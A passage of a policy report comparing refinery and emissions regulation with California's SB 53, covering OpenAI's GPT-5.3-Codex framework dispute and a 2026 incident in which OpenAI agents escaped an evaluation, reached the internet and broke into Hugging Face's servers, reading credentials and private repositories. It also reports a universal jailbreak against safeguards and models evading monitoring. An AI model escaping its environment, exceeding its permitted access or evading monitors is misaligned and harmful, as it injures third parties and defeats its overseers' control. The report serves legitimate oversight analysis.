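The CSB described a "check the box" mentality, in which staff signed off on requirements they had not met. BP's own audits came close to exposing it. In 2004 the auditors noted that many relief valves had lacked engineering documents for about ten years. But the audit lasted only a week and looked mainly at management systems, with little checking of what staff did. The Baker Panel found that BP's audits at all five refineries concentrated on whether legally required systems were in place, much like the internal checks at Knight and TD Bank.

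OSHA's standard required a review when a company changed its chemicals, equipment or procedures, but not when it cut its budget, merged with another company or reduced its staff. The CSB thought the disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed the safety effects of organizational changes like these, and it recommended that OSHA require companies to do so.

### Inspections before and after

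OSHA planned to enforce the standard through comprehensive inspections lasting weeks or months. From 1995 to March 2005, its federal staff carried out nine such planned inspections in the industries it had targeted, none at an oil refinery. Texas City had one planned process safety inspection, in 1998, under a local programme. OSHA's other visits followed accidents, complaints or referrals, or arose from inspections of other companies. In the twenty years before the explosion, at least ten people died in incidents at the site, and OSHA collected $77,860 in penalties.

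OSHA had few inspectors trained to enforce its process standard. It also tended to send them to workplaces with high injury rates, so a refinery with a low rate attracted less attention. OSHA had recognized this problem in 1990, when it promised in its report on the Phillips explosion to take the risk of catastrophe into account. Fifteen years later, it was still using injury rates, the same outcome measure that misled BP, to help decide where to enforce the process standard.

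British regulators were much more thorough. By the time of the CSB's report, their specialists were spending 80 to 150 days a year on planned inspections at each of the country's nine refineries. Inspection has limits, though, and the Grangemouth accidents had happened in Britain.

After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations at Texas City and fined BP $21 million. The fine was then a record, but it equalled about 1.4% of the financial losses from the accident, which exceeded $1.5 billion. OSHA returned in 2009 to check whether BP had made the repairs it promised in 2005. The U.S. Department of Labor then announced 270 notices for failing to correct earlier violations and 439 new wilful violations, some concerning pressure relief systems. Inspectors found these faults without a second explosion to direct them, which suggests that the contrast with inspections before the 2005 explosion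 was not due only to inspectors finding more faults after a disaster, the effect critics suspected in the Knight case.

BP disputed this account. The refinery's manager, Keith Casey, said its efforts to improve process safety were among the most strenuous the industry had ever seen, according to Claims Journal (2009). OSHA had also duplicated 29 of the notices through a clerical error, according to an agency fact sheet, so it reduced that part of the penalty from $56.7 million to $50.6 million. BP agreed to pay the reduced amount in 2010.

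The failure at Texas City is therefore stronger evidence against how the standard was enforced than against what it required. An inspector who asked for the relief study, or watched one restart, could probably have found serious violations before anyone died. Without such inspections, the standard did little to make BP finish the work, and the completed forms made the refinery look safer than it was.

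AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that the CSB had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from the case by April 2025. That is a good completion rate, but it doesn't measure the remaining risk. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) notes that the board cited Texas City again when it investigated a later fatal fire at the Toledo refinery, one of the five refineries the Baker Panel had reviewed.

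### Volkswagen's emissions on the road

BP's injury rate was a poor guide to explosions even when staff reported it honestly. Volkswagen's diesel cars show that a company can also cheat on a test that measures exactly what regulators want to limit. American law limits cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Volkswagen's diesels met the limit in the laboratory. In a study published in 2014, engineers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of two of them on ordinary roads. A Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW diesel mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagen results.

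In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in about 482,000 cars in the United States to detect emissions tests, using clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where emissions could reach 40 times the limit. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

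The emissions limit was a sensible outcome standard, since it restricted the pollution itself and let carmakers decide how to reduce it. Its weakness was that the test was predictable. Companies can distort injury figures more simply, by not reporting injuries. The Texas City safety plan listed as a risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences".

An AI developer that tunes its filter to a fixed set of test requests creates a milder version of the problem, even without intending to deceive anyone. The engineers in West Virginia caught Volkswagen by measuring the same pollutant in conditions its software did not recognize as a test.

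## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

OSHA's standard let refineries decide much of the detail but set some duties outright, such as keeping equipment in good condition. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets fewer such duties. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but each developer decides nearly everything its framework promises. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation depended on how to interpret one row of a table that OpenAI had written.

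### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of these models that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

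A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights, and manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

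The law also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Developers may black out trade secrets and sensitive security details in what they publish, but must keep the full text for five years.

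Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have already happened, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke it. The framework duty is a process standard, but the reporting duty mostly depends on outcomes, so a serious near miss can fall outside it. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell outside it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

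SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its own framework through an honest mistake has still broken the law, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

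Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, which could greatly affect the size of a fine. TD Bank's fine grew so large because each day counted as a separate violation under the Bank Secrecy Act. If a court counted one violation per model, a fine would give a developer little reason to take any precaution that cost much more than $1 million, even if the attorney general caught every breach.

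The attorney general would also need evidence, and outsiders can rarely see whether a company followed its procedures. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and by requiring large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. But the law does not require an independent assessment. A framework must describe how the developer uses third parties, but the developer decides how much they do.

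### Whether the framework has to be adequate

SB 53 does not expressly require a framework to be adequate. The framework must describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" each of ten topics. One topic is how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before it deploys a model, but the law sets no standard of adequacy for that review. California's attorney general has no clear power to challenge a weak framework that a developer has followed faithfully, as the SEC can with an investment adviser's weak policy.

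An attorney general might still be able to challenge an empty framework. The law defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a page of good intentions arguably contains no protocols. Courts must also interpret the law liberally, in line with its purposes. In its findings, the legislature wrote that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care". But that phrase appears in a sentence about the legislature's intent to create more transparency, and it isn't in any of the law's duties. A court would probably reject an empty framework but accept a weak one that covered all ten topics. The Fifth Circuit took a similarly literal view when it held that M.D. Anderson needed only "a mechanism" for encryption.

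SB 53 therefore holds developers almost entirely to standards they write themselves. The state can punish a company for failing to follow its safety plan, but it can do little about a flawed plan that the company has described honestly. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summarized the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly".

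There is a reasonable case for writing the law this way. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Many of the tests that developers relied on in 2024 are now useless because new models pass them easily, so a law requiring those tests would create paperwork without providing useful information. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical rules but objects to letting the companies that have to follow the rules write them.

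New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. New York's RAISE Act, as Gallagher describes it, likewise requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them. It is stricter than SB 53 in some respects, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but these provisions do not make a weak framework stronger.

### A High rating and a missing safeguard

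OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested this capability in three ways: with hacking puzzles, with a measure of how consistently the model could exploit known types of flaw in web applications, and with an attack on a simulated network from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the threshold on all three tests.

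OpenAI regarded passing all three tests as necessary for a High rating, but not as proof that a model was that capable, because the tests were easier than attacking a real, well-defended target. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out the possibility.

The rating required safeguards against misuse. OpenAI installed several, including automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for people who often used the riskier functions. But testers at the UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards on many different requests. It worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. SB 53 lets the company decide whether the risk is low enough, and OpenAI judged it "sufficiently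 minimized" despite this result, partly because it expected such jailbreaks to be hard to find and thought it could still detect the people who used them.

The Midas Project's complaint was about a different kind of safeguard, meant to protect against the model itself. A misaligned model with strong hacking skills might disable the monitoring around it or sabotage research while OpenAI's staff were using it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against this in some circumstances. The Midas Project claimed that the High rating had triggered this requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have met it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

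OpenAI had largely conceded the second part in the system card. It was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but asynchronously, so it checked the model's actions only after they happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this did not prevent harm well enough for a safeguards report, the document in which the company explains why its protections are sufficient. The dispute was therefore about whether the framework required these safeguards at all.

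### Two readings of one table

The framework's cybersecurity table has separate columns for capabilities, risks and safeguards. One item in the safeguards column of the High row requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The item has no other condition, and the Midas Project reads it literally.

OpenAI relied on the column next to it, which describes two risks. A model could help attackers operate on a larger scale, or it could get past OpenAI's own controls. The framework describes the second risk as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI wrote in a system card note that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability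 and long-range autonomy, and it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

Other parts of the framework bear on the question too.

| What the OpenAI framework contains | Which reading it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement in the safeguards column with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's | OpenAI could easily have written the condition there. |
| A description of the risk that mentions autonomy | OpenAI's | A safeguard against a risk seems unnecessary if the risk cannot arise. |
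| A procedure for choosing safeguards that starts from plausible routes to harm | OpenAI's | Without autonomy, the route may not be plausible. |
| A separate entry on long-range autonomy, which suggests a misalignment report for models with High capability in any area | The Midas Project's, weakly | If autonomy were needed in both places, the cyber requirement would add little. |
| "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of the arguments a safeguards report can make | The Midas Project's | Weak autonomy is a way to satisfy the requirement, so it is hardly an exemption from it. |

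The Midas Project has the better reading. The last row is the most persuasive, because the framework already let OpenAI argue in a safeguards report that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group would then have reviewed the evidence. By treating autonomy as a precondition, OpenAI made that report unnecessary. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. But OpenAI's reading is not absurd, because the two columns belong to the same row, and someone who wrote the table with the second risk in mind might well have assumed the condition carried over.

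Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed good grounds to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already ranked first in the world on measures of the length of tasks a model could complete alone.

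Some of the evidence in the system card also fits poorly with OpenAI's conclusion. Testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model still finding new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. A model can also reach High by automating cyber operations from end to end against reasonably hardened targets, which is close to the framework's definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI rated the model High because it could not rule out that ability, but then treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy, which its tests could not rule out either. If it had applied the same caution to both questions, it would have needed the safeguards on either reading.

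### What the attorney general did

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, after the Hugging Face breach, experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards. The attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and sued in November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The lawsuit centres on that breach, and the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

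SB 53 does not specify whose reading counts when a company's own framework is unclear, and a case over GPT-5.3-Codex would have raised that question. In contract disputes, courts often resolve an ambiguity against the party that wrote the text. This would be a sensible rule for self-written standards, since the developer chose the words and could have fixed them before releasing the model. Deferring to what the company says it meant would let a developer decide the meaning of a promise after learning how hard it would be to keep.

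The false-statement clause would have been harder to use. OpenAI had disclosed the ambiguity, the limits of its monitoring and its lack of robust autonomy tests in the same document that announced the model, so it could plausibly argue that its statements about compliance were reasonable and made in good faith. However, critics drew most of their evidence from those disclosures, and disclosure would not have excused a failure to follow the framework.

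Nobody has reported any harm from the missing safeguards, so a rule based on harm would not have covered this case. OpenAI failed to implement its framework if the Midas Project is right. If OpenAI is right, it drafted the framework badly, leading readers to expect a protection it never intended to provide.

### A separate document for the regulator

The easiest way to avoid this sort of dispute is to promise less in the document that the law enforces. Suppose one developer promises to test its safeguards every month, and another promises to test them "as appropriate". Both have described their approach, but the first breaks the law if it skips a month. To act against the second, the attorney general would have the same problem the FTC had with LabMD, proving that a vague duty required something in particular. A third developer that tests every week but promises nothing definite is legally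 safer than the first, and outsiders can't tell that it is more careful.

Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. It said this would be its framework under SB 53, while the *Responsible Scaling Policy* would remain "our voluntary safety policy". The voluntary policy would reflect what Anthropic thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law. Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner and objects that it defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

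OpenAI has made a similar division. It presents its new *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law, meant to meet "baseline legal requirements". The *Preparedness Framework* remains OpenAI's own approach, including where its practices go further than the law. The two documents describe nearly the same level of cyber capability, which the new one calls Tier 2. But the new framework gives examples of what a Tier 2 model can do in place of the old one's list of required safeguards. It also has no counterpart to the disputed line about misalignment. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" in general terms and commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

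The document is undated, and it is unclear whether it was already OpenAI's legal framework in February. If it was, the attorney general might have had no power to enforce the line the Midas Project relied on. OpenAI could have made that argument publicly at the time, but the defence Nolan reported was about what the *Preparedness Framework* meant.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is broader than the older *Preparedness Framework* in some ways, probably partly because of SB 53. The *Preparedness Framework* addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas the *Frontier Governance Framework* uses California's much lower figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. It also has a separate category for loss of control, with three tiers. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory, and although SB 53 can make a company write about a risk, it can't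 make the company commit to much.

Keeping two documents also has an advantage. A company that could be fined for missing any goal it published might publish fewer goals, and a voluntary policy lets it be ambitious in public. Outsiders can still hold the company to that policy through public criticism, as the Midas Project did. The drawback is that the state then cannot enforce the promises people care about most.

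### When a promise becomes inconvenient

Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause development. The promise was in its voluntary policy, so SB 53 did not require the company to justify the change.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a reason that applies to any strict rule a company writes for itself. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding such a capability could force a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. The pressure resembles the problem with penalizing companies for faults they have found themselves. It may also be relevant to GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI's obligations,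 as it read them, depended on its finding about the model's autonomy.

Other companies have revised their promises or interpreted them narrowly:

- OpenAI's April 2025 revision stopped treating persuasion as one of the framework's main risk categories and allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. The same revision added the requirement for misalignment safeguards that later caused the dispute, so it strengthened some promises as it weakened others.
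- xAI's final framework, published in August 2025, promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models.
- Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and at first said that its existing evaluations applied. It later said it had carried out more.

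The Google case points to another weakness in SB 53. A developer must publish a new safety summary when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, but the developer decides whether a modification is substantial, following a process described in its own framework. Google and its critics disagreed about this kind of judgement. The Midas Project suspected that the updated Deep Think was running on an unannounced model, because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later.

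SB 53 makes revisions to a company's safety framework easier to see, since the company must publish them with a justification, but it sets no standard for the justification. A company may weaken a promise because the promise was badly designed, as Anthropic argued about its three-month testing deadline, or because keeping it became expensive, and the law treats both the same. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of its framework, which would mean writing the autonomy condition into the requirement. That change would be lawful, but it should not excuse a breach of the earlier wording.

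### Grades for twelve frameworks

How much the frameworks promise matters more when the law enforces whatever they contain. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published the most detailed attempt to measure this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them against a stated tolerance, treating them with safeguards, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard, and firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider".

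| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
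| Best score on each criterion combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

These scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard that they call aspirational. It may be unfair to expect a young industry to match nuclear power. The last row is more telling because it uses only promises that at least one of the twelve companies had already made. A company that copied the best of its competitors' promises would score three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow practices from other industries without waiting for new science. For example, seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

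The study measures what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues point out that a careful company with a short policy could score below a careless one with a long policy. The grades also don't measure whether the promised procedures would work. A company could earn credit for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. Scoring also took judgement, and the researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third.

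*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) is even harsher. The conclusion in its title may go slightly too far, since the framework uses the word "require" for some safeguards, including the ones in dispute. But OpenAI's interpretation of that requirement four months later supports the paper's general point.

Graders and prosecutors give companies opposite incentives. SaferAI gives more credit for a firm promise, but under SB 53 a company may be penalized for breaking that promise if it appears in the framework the law requires. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but argue that frameworks are meant to create that accountability. A company can avoid the conflict by keeping a voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework. The researchers graded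 Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of its compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive. The highest score in the study therefore belongs to a document that Anthropic does not use to comply with SB 53 and has since rewritten.

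## The Hugging Face incident and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a missing safeguard, with no reported harm. In July 2026, other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Four months later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had followed careless procedures, made misleading promises and endangered the public. No court has yet ruled on these claims. Most of what is publicly known about the incident comes from OpenAI, which has conceded several facts Bonta relies on but has not conceded that it broke the law.

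### A security test that reached another company

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws on its own. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to its main public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person directing each one.

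No OpenAI model had ever solved any of 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks got onto the internet without OpenAI's permission and broke into outside systems to look for the answers. This did not raise their scores, because most of them already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted.

The dates below come from OpenAI's account, with two additions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's technical report, mentions the June alert, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* mentions the report to law enforcement.

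| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity. On-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. It makes repairs and then resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
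| July 11–12 | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and widen their access. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose, and says it has told law enforcement. |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it makes the connection to Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
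| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a full technical report. |

Axios reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained passwords and other credentials, saw some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services. The agents also read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI and gained administrator access to part of its research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

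OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", took the research model out of use and paused some of its training. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation, the company now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

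Two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page independent analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week was the right one for studying how the agents behaved, but it excluded the warnings of May and June and the decision to keep the evaluation running. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the period that matters most in judging its procedures. PwC's assessments of Facebook had a similar limit, since Facebook's managers chose what PwC would test.

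### Below the reporting threshold

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's government said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of the law's reporting duty applies only after serious harm, and the breach did not cause the kind of harm that triggers it.

It is harder to say whether the law's provision on models that deceive their developers applies. OpenAI's agents certainly got around its controls, but it is less clear that they deceived anyone, since OpenAI's staff could see some of their messages as early as May. The exception for tests meant to provoke deception would probably not have helped OpenAI, because ExploitGym tested hacking skill. The law may therefore not cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's servers without hiding it, even though it may cover one that conceals a smaller breach.

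Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have approved the original bill. Whether SB 1047 would have covered the incident depends on which of its duties is considered.

Wiener has a good case on reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested. The harm would not have had to happen. A developer could hardly argue that a swarm of agents breaking into another company fell outside that definition, though it might dispute how much the risk had grown.

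The bill's duty of reasonable care fits the incident less well. The duty concerned critical harms, meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. The breach did far less damage than that, although a duty of care can apply to a danger before the harm occurs. The duty also might not have applied yet, because the bill required a developer to take reasonable care over a model's safeguards before using it for anything beyond training or "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI's models were still under evaluation. The state could have argued that an evaluation in which models could reach the open internet was not reasonable. It could also have relied on another provision, which required a developer to have a written safety protocol, consistent with its duty of reasonable care, before it began to train the model.

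SB 1047 would probably have required a report, and it would have let the state argue about whether OpenAI's plan was good enough. SB 53 doesn't let the state argue that. This doesn't mean SB 1047 would have prevented the breach.

### From investigation to lawsuit

Other states acted before California did. A group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 4 (Iowa Attorney General, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Alabama announced a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

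Bonta opened his investigation in early September. He already had some leverage over OpenAI because he had approved its corporate restructuring in 2025 with conditions. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, describes a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September, which he announced in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on November 16. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which cites the BBC.

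The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community at large. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is such conduct because it puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. SB 53 is not in the caption, and press accounts of the suit describe only the same two claims. It could still be relevant, because the state can use a breach of another statute to show that a business practice was unlawful.

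Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous, robust monitoring that its *Preparedness Framework* calls for. Under SB 53, the state would first have to show that this voluntary policy was OpenAI's legal framework. It can avoid that step under the Unfair Competition Law by treating the policy as a statement to the public and arguing that the statement was misleading, much as the government did with Facebook's statements to its users. Putting ambitious promises in a voluntary document therefore protects a developer less than it might seem.

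### What California alleges

The attorney general makes his allegations "on information and belief", the usual phrase for claims a party expects to prove later. The table sorts the main allegations and lists them alongside OpenAI's statements in its own reports.

| Allegation | Type | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight. | Inadequate procedures | Its production safeguards and reasoning monitors did not run on these tests. It had tested and validated the environment. |
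| It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. | Inadequate procedures | Some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. |
| It did not follow its own policies, including on monitoring. | Inadequate procedures | The monitors were absent. It has not conceded that this broke a policy. |
| It assured the public that such tests took place under strict control and constant oversight. | Misleading statements | It has not conceded this. It describes its response to the incident as extensive and transparent. |
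| Its agents attacked Hugging Face and later turned out to have attacked others. | Harm | It accepts that its models broke into Hugging Face and gained access to some other outside systems. |
| It has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. | Danger to the public | According to the state, OpenAI supplied this figure. |

The allegations about procedures are the best supported by public evidence, because OpenAI has described the gaps itself. In its public summary, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report it published the same day, it wrote "could have", as quoted by Axios. The difference may matter in court, because a company can accept that it could have acted sooner without accepting that it was careless.

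Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's defence will probably focus on which of its staff knew what. It has written that the people who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although another team had seen some of it in May. Two Sigma's position was worse, since its staff had known of the exact weakness for years, while OpenAI had about six weeks between the first observation and the break-in. But a failure to share warnings between teams is itself a fault in a company's procedures, which makes it hard to use as an excuse.

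The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own alert on July 19 started the investigation, and that it then notified Hugging Face. If OpenAI is right, its monitoring worked, but only about a week after the agents got in.

The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, describes OpenAI as having knowingly developed and tested dangerous models. The 80 incidents would support the claim that it knew, but the Guardian's report, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, does not explain what they were. Some may have been as minor as an agent opening a web page it should not have. Like BP's count of leaks, a count of incidents is a much better guide to danger than the number of people hurt,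 but only if someone records how serious each event was and how many tests the company ran.

Bonta blames OpenAI for the lack of detail. He alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives this allegation as much prominence as the breach itself. If the allegation is true, the state has sued partly to get the evidence it would need to judge OpenAI's procedures.

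### What the state wants

Bonta is asking for an injunction to change how OpenAI operates, an order ending the alleged nuisance, the profits from the practices he challenges, and civil penalties. Headwaters Wire reports a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group.

As with SB 53, the total depends on what counts as a violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. The state also alleges that the agents took about 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face, and if each counted as a violation, the total would be $88 million. Counting misleading statements to millions of users could make the total much larger. At the lower end, the penalty would matter far less to OpenAI than the injunction.

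A general order to use adequate safeguards could be as hard to enforce as the FTC's order against LabMD, so the state would do better to ask for specific measures. OpenAI's new rule of pausing a run within 30 minutes of an unexplained severe alert would be a good one, because an inspector could use the company's logs to check whether it was followed.

### OpenAI's answer

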